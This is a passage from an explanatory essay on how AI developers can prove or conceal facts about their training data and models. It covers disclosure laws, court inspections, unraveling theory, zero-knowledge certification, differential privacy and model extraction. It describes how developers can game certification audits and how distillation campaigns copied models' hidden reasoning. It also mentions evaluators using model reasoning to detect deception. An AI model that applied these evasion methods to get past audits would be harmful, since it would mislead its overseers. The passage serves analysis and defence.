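California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and which xAI is still challenging, requires a similar "high-level summary" from developers. They must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data, roughly how much there is, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also say whether any of it is under copyright. Almost any large collection of web pages includes copyrighted material, so the novelist can't learn anything about her own book from a truthful "yes".

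Neither law requires an outsider to check each summary against the data before publication. Developers have some reason to be accurate because a false summary could bring legal trouble, but someone would first have to discover that it was false. The summaries are probably more useful for deciding what to ask next than for settling a dispute.

### Inspection under court order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint came with a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had closely reproduced Times articles. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of extraction evidence sound, but it covered only articles that the model had memorised. To find other Times articles used in training, the newspaper's lawyers needed to search the training data.

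OpenAI gave lawyers for the Times and other newspapers two virtual machines to search its training data for their articles. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the original names and folders, so the lawyers said they couldn't use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used the articles to build its models. They also said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested.

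In a separate case, lawyers for a group of authors agreed to read OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. Arrangements like this protect the developer's secrets and any personal information in the data, but the public learns what the lawyers found only if it appears in a filing or ruling.

A lawsuit can also expose people who have nothing to do with it. The court in the Times case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed but without the users' consent, so that the newspapers could see how often the model reproduced their work.

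Court cases have produced some of the clearest answers about training data. In authors' suit against Anthropic, a judge wrote in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and authors could look up their titles in a public list. The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, but not necessarily which ones it trained on. No summary or proof had revealed as much, and getting this information took a lawsuit that few individual novelists could afford to bring.

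The table compares what the main methods could tell the novelist.

| Method | Who sees the data | Could it show that the developer used her novel? | Could it show that it didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Nobody outside the developer | Yes, for small models | Yes, for small models and a chosen threshold of similarity |
| zkLLMPoT | Nobody outside the developer | Only as a hint | No |
| Membership inference | Nobody outside the developer | Only with a canary, a watermark or a long extract | No |
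| EU and California summaries | Nobody outside the developer | Rarely, since they don't have to list works | No |
| Court-ordered inspection | Lawyers and experts sworn to secrecy | Yes, if the data still exists | Only if the record is complete |

Lawyers who inspect training data can search only what the developer kept and chose to present. Before authors sued OpenAI, it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3, according to court papers unsealed in 2024. Cryptography could address part of this problem with little extra work. If a developer published a commitment to its dataset when it started training, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest, an inspector could later check that the files presented were the same ones. The developer could still delete the files or train on others that it had left out of the commitment, but it couldn't remove a single novel before the inspection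 without being detected.

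## Does the ability to prove become a duty to reveal?

A developer could publish a commitment to its dataset with very little effort, so once several have done it, the novelist may start to wonder what the others are hiding. The same could happen with any fact that is easy to prove. People with good news volunteer it, and everyone else's silence starts to look like bad news. Economists call this unraveling. If it runs its full course, the power to reveal selectively has very little value, because nearly everyone reveals everything.

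### Why silence looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three". Buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

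Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can prove its score for free. Hospitals know the five scores but not which developer has which. They assume each silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones, so a developer discloses if its own score is above that average.

| Round | Silent at the start | Their average | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
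| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The last developer never discloses anything, but the hospitals now know that its score is 10. The developer with 50 lost nothing by staying silent at first, and had to disclose only because the two better developers had left the silent group.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who may withhold any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman withholds nothing.

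These results depend on the strong assumptions that proof is free, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom adds that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The credential with eight statements nearly lets the hospital do this, because the hospital can count the unopened hashes. Decoy hashes therefore protect the holder by keeping the hospital from knowing whether any statements remain undisclosed.

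Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. If a developer has eight test results and the hospital has time for three, the developer shows its best three, say 95, 91 and 88. The hospital then assumes the other five are no higher than 88, but it doesn't have to assume the worst.

Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose or only forbid them to lie. In his model, forbidding lies is enough. If the same were true for AI, regulators could punish false claims and rely on customers' suspicion to make developers disclose the rest. But that suspicion evidently didn't prevent developers' average transparency score from falling in 2025.

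### From products to people

Posner, who regards much of personal privacy as concealment, later wrote that he found it hard to see how people could avoid "voluntarily" surrendering their privacy, "making the legal protection of privacy futile".

The law professor Scott Peppet used that remark as the epigraph to *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), an article about how unraveling affects individuals. He argues that digital technology has made personal facts much easier to prove, so people with clean medical records and good credit scores will disclose them to get better terms, and others will then have to do the same or accept what people assume about them. Some drivers already let insurers track their cars, and some tenants and job applicants supply verified reports on their drug tests and criminal records. In The Health Care Blog's *The Quantified Self* (2011), Peppet wonders whether people might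 one day have to track themselves, for example to prove that they are good parents.

Privacy law mostly tries to stop others from taking information without permission. It offers little protection here, because everyone gives permission. *Unraveling Privacy* therefore urges privacy scholars to pay attention to the economics of signaling as well as to data collection.

One reply is that markets work better when people don't know everything about each other. *Privacy and Markets* points out that a buyer who doesn't know how a seller voted can concentrate on price and quality. If the seller could prove he had voted for the buyer's favourite politician, he might win the sale with a worse product. This is a good answer to the claim that more information always makes markets more efficient. But a seller with popular opinions still gains by announcing them, so the benefit to the market doesn't stop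 unraveling.

### What remains of control

The developer with a score of 30 was always free to stay silent, and nobody else could read its score. It disclosed the score because it would have lost customers by staying silent.

This is a problem for the view that privacy is control, especially when the facts are personal. Suppose several applicants for a job volunteer proof that they aren't pregnant, and another applicant reluctantly provides it too. The employer never asked for proof, and the pressure came from the other applicants, who were only trying to get the job. A defender of source control has to decide whether this pressure counts as coercion. If it doesn't, the reluctant applicant has lost no privacy, which is hard to believe. If it does, many ordinary commercial disclosures are also losses of privacy, because people make them to get a better deal.

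The access view avoids this difficulty but doesn't explain why her case is troubling and the developer's isn't. Contextual integrity explains the difference better. An employer shouldn't choose staff by whether they are pregnant, so the flow of that information is wrong even if every applicant volunteers it. But a hospital ought to know how safe its software is, and unraveling would help it find out.

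### Unraveling in the laboratory

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) tested the theory on 204 people in Berlin. They played in groups of six, as workers who each knew their own productivity and could pay 100 points to reveal it. Workers who revealed it earned their productivity minus the 100 points, while the others each earned the average productivity of everyone who stayed silent. Each group played 15 rounds, rotating through three markets. The instructions called productivity a worker's "health status" and the proof a health certificate in some sessions, and mentioned only numbers in the rest.

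| Market | The six productivities | Predicted to reveal | Revealed, health wording | Revealed, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 210, 230, 260, 300, 600 | 16.7% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| B | 200, 448, 510, 551, 582, 607 | 83.3% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| C | 200, 280, 360, 440, 520, 600 | 50.0% | 36.1% | 44.8% |

In market A, theory predicts that only the best worker will reveal. If everyone stays silent, each worker earns 300 points. By revealing, the best worker gets 500 but cuts the others to 240 each. Total earnings fall from 1,800 to 1,700 because the certificate costs 100 points and creates nothing of value.

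Results in Market B were much further from the prediction. The worker with 448 should reveal, but only if all four better workers do. In that case silence pays 324, the average of 200 and 448, while revealing pays 348. If the worker with 510 also stays silent, silence pays 386 and revealing is a mistake. The worker with 448 therefore has to predict what the next worker up will do, and that worker has to make the same kind of prediction, and so on to the top. Only about a third of the participants in this position revealed, compared with 85% of the top workers under the health wording and 96% under the neutral one.

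Benndorf and colleagues conclude that many people don't reason that many steps ahead. The errors fit this explanation, since staying silent takes little reasoning. Under the health wording, workers who should have stayed silent revealed only 6.2% of the time, while workers who should have revealed stayed silent 34.2% of the time.

Participants revealed less when the fact was presented as being about their health, although the payments were the same and nobody's real health was involved. The difference in how often they revealed it was statistically clear only in market C, but the result suggests that some people value privacy for its own sake, which the theory leaves out.

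This experiment replaced the employers with a formula that always gave the correct interpretation of silence, so the shortfall came entirely from the workers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied how people interpret silence. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

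Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so they guessed too high. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. Senders with low numbers often had good reason to stay silent, whereas many of the silent workers in Berlin were making a mistake.

Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a model every few years gets little feedback, and it may never learn the scores that developers withheld. It might do better with a fixed rule, such as treating every missing safety result as a failure.

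In another laboratory labour market, participants played the employers as well as the workers. The employers bid less competitively for workers who revealed than for those who didn't, which made revealing less attractive. Outside the laboratory, Ginger Jin had earlier found that American health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance with medical care, disclosed only some of what they could about their quality.

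In *Behavioral Forces Driving Information Unraveling* (2022), Benndorf and colleagues observe that experiments haven't produced complete unraveling. They had suggested earlier that it might go further in real markets, where people can often wait to see what others disclose and so don't need to think five steps ahead. People may also feel entitled to be paid for qualities they worked for, whereas the experiment assigned productivity at random.

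### What stops unraveling

Even if everyone is perfectly rational, unraveling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose each of the five developers must pay to prove its score, and we measure that cost in the same points as the scores.

| Cost of proof | Who discloses | How hospitals value the silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 70, 50, 30 | 10 |
| 15 | 90, 70, 50 | 20 |
| 25 | 90, 70 | 30 |
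| 45 | Nobody | 50 |

If disclosure costs 15, the developer with 30 is left with the equivalent of 15 after disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent and be taken for a 20. Faster proof systems and cheap enclaves lower these costs, which also makes it harder for people with unflattering facts to hide them by staying silent.

Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute for costly proof. A lawyer can't easily prove that he is good, but he can charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. A developer could similarly promise to compensate the hospital for every dosing error. If the compensation covered the whole loss, the hospital wouldn't need to know the error rate, so the developer could keep it secret. But both sides must be able to recognise an error afterwards, and money doesn't fully compensate for a child's injury.

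Unraveling also stops if readers can't tell whether the silent party has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each of the five scores, but only one of each pair has tested its model. The five untested developers have to stay silent. The tested developers that scored 90, 70 and 50 disclose their scores. The remaining seven developers average about 41, so the one that knows its score is 30 is better off staying silent too.

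This gives developers a reason not to test. In *Does Imperfect Data Privacy Stop People from Collecting Personal Information?* (2017), Schudy and Utikal studied the same incentive in people deciding whether to take something like an HIV test. Theory predicted that nobody would take the test if they had to disclose the result, and that everyone would if it stayed private. Behaviour in the laboratory differed in the predicted direction, but participants still took the test nearly every time when there was a 50% chance that the result would leak. A duty to disclose results therefore works better together with a duty to test, at least where the law can reasonably impose one, which is much easier for developers than for patients.

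People who refuse on principle also make silence harder to interpret. In a German experiment, about one in six participants refused to sell their personal data, passing up as much as €50. If a landlord knows that some tenants withhold their records on principle, he learns less from any one tenant's silence. Some landlords will wrongly suspect these tenants, but their refusal protects others who do have something to hide.

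*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that silence can also persist when readers have only a few ways to respond. Suppose the hospitals all pay the same fixed price and buy any model with an expected score of at least 45. If all five developers stay silent, each model's expected score is the average, 50, so all five make the sale. The developer with 90 could prove its score but would gain nothing by it.

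An auditor can limit unraveling by restricting what its credentials can prove. If a developer can choose its own threshold and prove "at least 70", it is in the same position as the apple seller, and hospitals will conclude that its score is exactly 70. If the auditor instead certifies only whether a score is at least 50, the top three developers all show a pass, and hospitals value each of them at 70. The other two show nothing, and hospitals value each of them at 20. Hospitals learn which developers scored at least 50 without learning anyone's exact score.

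A rule against asking about personal facts is a weak remedy on its own, because applicants with good news will volunteer it. A rule against *using* the information is stronger. The American Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from setting premiums by genetic test results, so a healthy customer gains nothing by showing hers. Such a rule can be hard to enforce when decisions depend on judgement, because an employer who has seen a health certificate can always give another reason for hiring its owner. The secret ballot goes further by making it impossible to prove how someone voted. Voters leave with no receipt, so an employer who wanted to reward loyal voters couldn't tell who they were.

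### Revealing only if the other side does

In a negotiation both sides usually have secrets, and revealing one can be costly even when it isn't embarrassing. Suppose the hospital would pay up to $70,000 for a year's use of the model, and the developer would accept anything over $50,000. Any price in between benefits both. But if the hospital proves that it would pay $70,000, the developer will ask for nearly that much. The hospital gains nothing by revealing its maximum, so it has no reason to start the unraveling.

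*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases like this, in which the receiver uses what it learns to leave the sender no better off than if there were no deal. Many outcomes are then possible, and in some the sender is worse off than if she had no evidence to disclose. If both sides bluff instead, they may miss a deal they both wanted.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that a bargainer can gain by committing to a choice that depends on what the other side does. Later theorists imagined players who write computer programs that read each other's code before acting. Such conditional commitments matter most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. An unconditional promise to cooperate only invites betrayal, but a program that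 cooperates if the other program will also cooperate gives the other player a reason to submit a similar one.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea from actions to information. Each party's program can reveal its private facts on conditions that depend on the other party's program. The hospital could submit a program that reveals the hospital's limit if the developer's program will reveal the developer's limit and accept the price halfway between. If the developer submits a matching program, they agree on $60,000 and each gains $10,000. If the developer's program would use the hospital's limit to raise the price, the hospital's program reveals nothing.

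DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a game theory result showing that self-interested players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Their theorem gives conditions under which the parties can reach an agreement that is efficient even in hindsight, meaning that once all the facts are known, no other agreement would have made one party better off without making another worse off. The parties don't need a mediator who sees both sides' secrets.

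Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, because the first has to predict the second, which has to predict the first. A known solution is for each program to skip the simulation with some small probability and cooperate, so that the chain eventually ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on this work to construct programs that disclose information conditionally. In the resulting equilibrium, neither party can expect to gain more than a small amount, ε, by submitting a different program.

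*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that parties may be unwilling or unable to reveal their strategies or source code, and that their commitments may be incompatible. The hospital's program may accept only the halfway price while the developer's accepts only $65,000, in which case neither side reveals anything. An enclave could run both programs without showing either side the other's code, but both sides would have to trust the enclave's maker.

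Conditional disclosure protects the hospital from revealing its limit and getting nothing in return, but not from suspicion if it refuses to take part. Under the halfway rule, a hospital with a very high limit has the most reason to refuse, because revealing that limit would raise the price. If most hospitals submit a program, the developer may guess that the others can afford to pay more.

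## What a valid proof leaves out and what it gives away

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves, whether the developer discloses a score willingly or because silence would look bad. The hospital wants to know whether a model will be safe for its patients, whereas the developer can prove that a committed model correctly answered 841 of 1,000 particular questions. This difference lets the developer mislead the hospital without proving anything false. Each true statement also reveals some information, so a developer that proves many may reveal more than it intended.

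### Where a true proof can mislead

| What can go wrong | What helps | What the remedy can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer serves a different model from the one the auditor tested | A commitment to the weights, with a proof or attestation for each answer | Changes to instructions or filters, unless the commitment covers them |
| The developer knew the test questions in advance, or they don't resemble real use | Fresh questions, drawn after the developer commits | Patients unlike those in the auditor's sample |
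| The proved property isn't the one that matters | Better judgement about what to test | Harms that nobody thought of |
| The developer feeds false data into a correct calculation | Signatures from whoever supplied each record | Records that were already wrong when someone signed them |
| The developer withholds worse results | A public register that lists each audit before it begins | Audits outside the register |

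Commitments work well against model switching. *FairProof* (2024), a system that certifies fairness, uses a commitment to ensure that every customer's answer comes from the same secret model.

Cryptography can't help much when the property is badly chosen. Suppose a bank proves that its lending model meets "demographic parity", which here means approving men and women at the same rate. A model that approved applicants at random would meet this standard. The hospital has the same problem with its 84.1%, because the 159 wrong answers could include every question about children's doses.

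### Testing after the commitment

Auditing a model on a test set its developer already knows is more dangerous than many designers of these systems assumed. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a developer could get a valid certificate for a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, and customers would have received the model the auditor tested.

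Most of these experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network trained on employment data had a smaller gap, scoring 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data, but a 19-point drop would still matter a great deal to a hospital.

Luck and colleagues use the term "cryptographic model certification" for systems in which a developer proves to an auditor that a secret model has some property. Earlier definitions of security covered only the model's behaviour on the audit set. The new definition covers the whole population from which the auditor draws that set, and it has four requirements:

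- A model that has the property passes, except with a small probability.
- The developer can't change the model after committing to it.
- The auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- A model that clearly lacks the property fails with high probability, even if the developer cheats.

The word "clearly" is needed because no finite test can reliably separate a model just above the line from one just below it.

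To meet these requirements, the steps follow the same order as in zkLLMPoT. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then draws the test questions at random and reveals them, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on them. This makes the audit set independent of both the model and its training data.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three can't withstand a dishonest developer as they stand, and in one of these the developer supplies the audit data itself. The other three don't specify when the developer first sees the test data, and their designers suggest using public datasets, which a developer could study beforehand. These three are easy to repair because only the order of the steps has to change, not the proofs.

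Of the three schemes that resist the problem, one requires the developer to commit before the customer reveals the test set. The other two, including FairProof, certify answers to customers' real queries, which also removes doubt about whether the audit set resembles real use. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), customers give the verifier commitments to their queries so that the developer can't alter the record before the audit.

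But real queries arrive only after the hospital has started using the model, when some patients may already have received bad advice. Luck and colleagues also note that one of these schemes assumes the developer and its customers don't collude. A developer that could pose as thousands of customers might fill the record with easy questions.

Fresh questions don't help when the property concerns the training data, because the developer has to choose that data. One of the nine schemes proves that a developer trained its model with differential privacy. Luck and colleagues show that a developer can run this procedure correctly on manipulated data and get much weaker privacy than the certificate states. They suggest having each person sign their own record, so that a proof could show that every record came from a different person. They leave an efficient version to future work.

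### How many questions are enough

Suppose the auditor draws *n* questions independently at random from a very large pool. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the model's measured accuracy is likely to be from its true accuracy on the whole pool:

P(|measured − true| ≥ *δ*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nδ*²)

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.01, which gives *δ* = √(ln 200 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 questions this is √(5.298 / 20,000), or about 0.016. The auditor therefore knows the model's accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points.

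| Fresh questions | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 40,000 | 0.8 points |

If the hospital's 1,000 questions were a fresh random sample, a score of 84.1% would mean the true figure was probably between 79% and 89%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and the margin doesn't depend on the size of the model. These margins are conservative because the inequality has to hold for any accuracy. For a model that is right about 84% of the time, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.9 points with 10,000 questions.

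Luck and colleagues turn the inequality into a rule for passing or failing a model. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 15% and sets *δ* at 2 percentage points. The auditor accepts any model with a measured error of up to 17%. With 10,000 questions, a model whose true error is 15% or less will fail less than once in a thousand audits, and one whose true error is above 19% will pass less than once in a thousand. Models with a true error between 15% and 19% may pass or fail.

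Proving 10,000 answers would be affordable, taking about 25 hours on one chip by the earlier figures for FlashProve. The questions probably cost more, because qualified people have to write them and check the answers, and because the developer usually sees them during the audit, which makes them hard to reuse. Luck and colleagues describe three ways around this problem: auditors can keep gathering fresh data, hide the questions with secure multi-party computation, or audit continuously on users' data. An enclave that hides the questions from the developer would also let the auditor reuse them.

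A good average can hide a bad result for a small group. If only 300 of the 10,000 questions concern children's doses, the margin for those questions is 9.4 points. A model that scored 84% on them could have a true accuracy below 75%.

These figures also assume a single audit. If a bad model has a 1% chance of passing, a developer that submits 100 bad models has about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. *Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015) describes multiple testing as a way data can be "used up". A public register of audits, like the advance announcements suggested earlier, would expose the 99 missing results, as long as each entry included the developer's commitment.

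The developer's private trials matter less. If the developer tries 27 versions on its own data and commits to the best, a fresh sample will still give a fair estimate for that version. The estimate is inflated only if the developer chooses among scores from finished audits.

### Certificates and rounding errors

No sample can rule out rare failures, so some certificates cover every input within a certain range instead. A model is "locally robust" at an input *x*₀ if every input within a distance *r* of *x*₀ gets the same classification. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms, where a typo in the symptoms shouldn't change the prediction.

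The PANDA system calculates an upper limit on how far a wrong answer's score could exceed the right answer's for any input in the range. If that limit is below zero, no small change to the input can alter the prediction. PANDA then proves in zero knowledge that the limit is correct. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, it produced a proof in 5 minutes, and checking one took 10 seconds.

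That is still thousands of times smaller than many language models. Each certificate covers only inputs close to one example, and it shows only that the answer stays the same for those inputs, not that the answer is right.

Rounding can make even this narrow claim false. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that certification methods usually assume exact numbers, while computers round them. Zero-knowledge proofs make the problem worse because their whole-number arithmetic loses more precision.

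Suppose the wrong answer could lead by at most 0.314 + 0.224 − 0.536 = 0.002. This bound is above zero, so the model may not be robust. If the prover rounds each number to two decimal places, the sum becomes 0.31 + 0.22 − 0.54 = −0.01, and the model gets a certificate that it shouldn't have.

Azkaban avoids this with sound interval analysis, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each value and always rounds outwards. In the example, each term in the upper limit is rounded up, which gives 0.32 + 0.23 − 0.53 = 0.02, and the model gets no certificate. Because the limits are cautious, some robust models will fail. Azkaban is up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system for certifying individual fairness in zero knowledge. PANDA also converts its numbers to rounded whole numbers, so anyone relying on its certificates should check that rounding can't produce a false one.

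Even a certificate computed with correct rounding may not hold for the model customers use, because that model rounds its calculations too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that none of the leading verification tools they know of guarantees the behaviour of a deployed network. Allowing for rounding can greatly reduce how much a tool can certify. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), one tool's single-precision analysis could certify almost nothing on four of the five models tested.

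Some systems try to avoid the problem by proving that each step of a computation is correct to within a small tolerance. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that this doesn't, in general, guarantee an accurate final answer. For any network, someone could build another that normally behaves identically but where tiny errors at each layer can steer the output almost anywhere within a set range. A developer would have to design its model this way on purpose, so the result provides little information about accidental errors. But it is a reason for caution about systems like FlashProve-Next, which accept steps that are correct to within the expected rounding error.

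### Small disclosures add up

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement it proves is true, but a verifier can combine several statements. Suppose the developer wants to hide its exact score, a whole number from 0 to 100, but will prove whether the score reaches any threshold a customer names.

| Is the score at least... | Answer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 51? | Yes | 51 to 100 |
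| 76? | Yes | 76 to 100 |
| 89? | No | 76 to 88 |
| 82? | Yes | 82 to 88 |
| 85? | No | 82 to 84 |
| 84? | Yes | 84 |

These six answers reveal the score. Seven are always enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities and there are only 101 possible scores. A score with one decimal place would take ten. The score can be revealed even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge and the questions come from different customers who later share their answers.

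Totals can expose individuals in the same way. Suppose a clinic won't say who has diabetes but will say how many cases there are in any pair of patients. Ann and Bea have one case between them, Bea and Cara have one, and Ann and Cara have two. So Ann and Cara have diabetes and Bea doesn't.

A single statistic can reveal something private about a person if someone sees it change, as with the two average ages earlier. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer who sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day an employee takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that this employee is pregnant.

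Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, a general result that computer scientists call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2017) warns that outsiders might be able to reconstruct an agency's confidential database from the statistics it publishes.

### A budget for privacy

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding noise. A calculation has ε-differential privacy if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether any one person's record was included.

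One person can change a count by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the published count is off by 10 on average.

The protection weakens with each release. If someone publishes ten such counts, each with fresh noise, the ten factors of 1.105 multiply to about 2.7, or e¹, so the releases together have a privacy loss of at most ε = 1. In general, *k* releases at ε each have a total privacy loss of at most *k*ε.

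The data's holder can set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and count every answer against it. *Every Query Counts* (2020) explains that once the budget is used up, nobody gets any more answers. The holder can give more answers from the same budget only by making each one noisier, and under this simple rule, ten times as many answers need ten times as much noise in each. Steinke shows that this can't be improved in general unless the holder accepts a tiny probability, such as one in a million, that the guarantee fails.

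The rule holds even if two clinics with records about the same patient don't coordinate. If each limits her privacy loss to 0.5, she loses at most 1 in total. But she may appear in dozens of databases, and usually nobody adds up the losses.

Someone also has to decide how to divide the budget. The 2017 paper on federal statistics describes this choice for the US Census Bureau, which could allocate more of its budget to statistics on small areas, which are used to draw electoral districts, or to statistics on small ethnic and racial groups. An auditor that tests a model on real patients' records has to choose between a precise overall score and precise scores for children or people with rare diseases.

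Differential privacy can also protect the auditor's hidden questions. A developer learns something about these questions from every score the auditor reports, and could use many scores to tune its models to them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) connects differential privacy with keeping results valid when people reuse data. An auditor that added a little noise to each score could reuse its questions for longer, though not forever.

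A privacy budget suits facts about many people. It can't hide a developer's own score from a hospital that needs to know it, because enough noise to hide the score would also make the score useless to the hospital. It also doesn't stop anyone from using general patterns to draw conclusions about an individual, as Target did from its customers' purchases.

### Copying a model from its answers

A model's answers also reveal something about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered an entire layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through ordinary paid access for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is far from a working copy, but it revealed the models' internal width, which OpenAI hadn't published.

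Coarse answers reveal less but aren't completely safe. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) reconstructed small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing from only the labels they gave, such as "7" or "coat". The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of test inputs, though these inputs were random numbers rather than real pictures, and the networks had only 16 units per layer.

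Larger networks are much harder to extract. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), one necessary step can become exponentially harder as a network gets deeper. However, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that, in theory, someone who can ask suitable questions can efficiently learn any "low-rank" language model, one with a particular simple mathematical structure.

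A company can copy a frontier model without its weights by training its own model on the frontier model's answers, which is called distillation. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the US, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory.

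A model's written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that outsiders got OpenAI's models to reproduce reasoning that the company hides from users. They did this without breaking any encryption or entering any database.

### What protection costs an auditor

Developers can limit the number of questions, give coarser answers or add noise. Each of these also makes the model harder to audit.

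Limits on the number of questions hinder an auditor the least, since a sample of 10,000 is far smaller than 16 million exchanges. But the campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped the auditor. A developer would have to detect linked accounts instead, or give known auditors a higher limit. Even a few thousand answers could be of some use to a copier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained copies on between 100 and 10,000 answers. They tested ten defences and found that how well a defence worked depended on the method of attack.

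Coarser answers can be very effective. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Outside evaluators use the same reasoning to look for deception or cheating, so they now need special access, which the developer can refuse.

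A fixed pass mark, like the one an auditor could use to limit unraveling, also keeps the exact score private. But with a pass mark of 80, the hospital can't tell if the score falls from 95 to 81 after an update.

Noise distorts a score more when the group is smaller. Suppose the auditor tests the model on 10,000 real patients' records and publishes a differentially private score with ε = 0.1. In 99% of cases, the noise changes the number of correct answers by no more than 46, or about half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling margin of 1.6 points. If only 300 of the patients are children, the same noise could move their score by 15 points. With 3,000 children, it would be about 1.5 points, so an auditor worried about dosing errors should include many more children.
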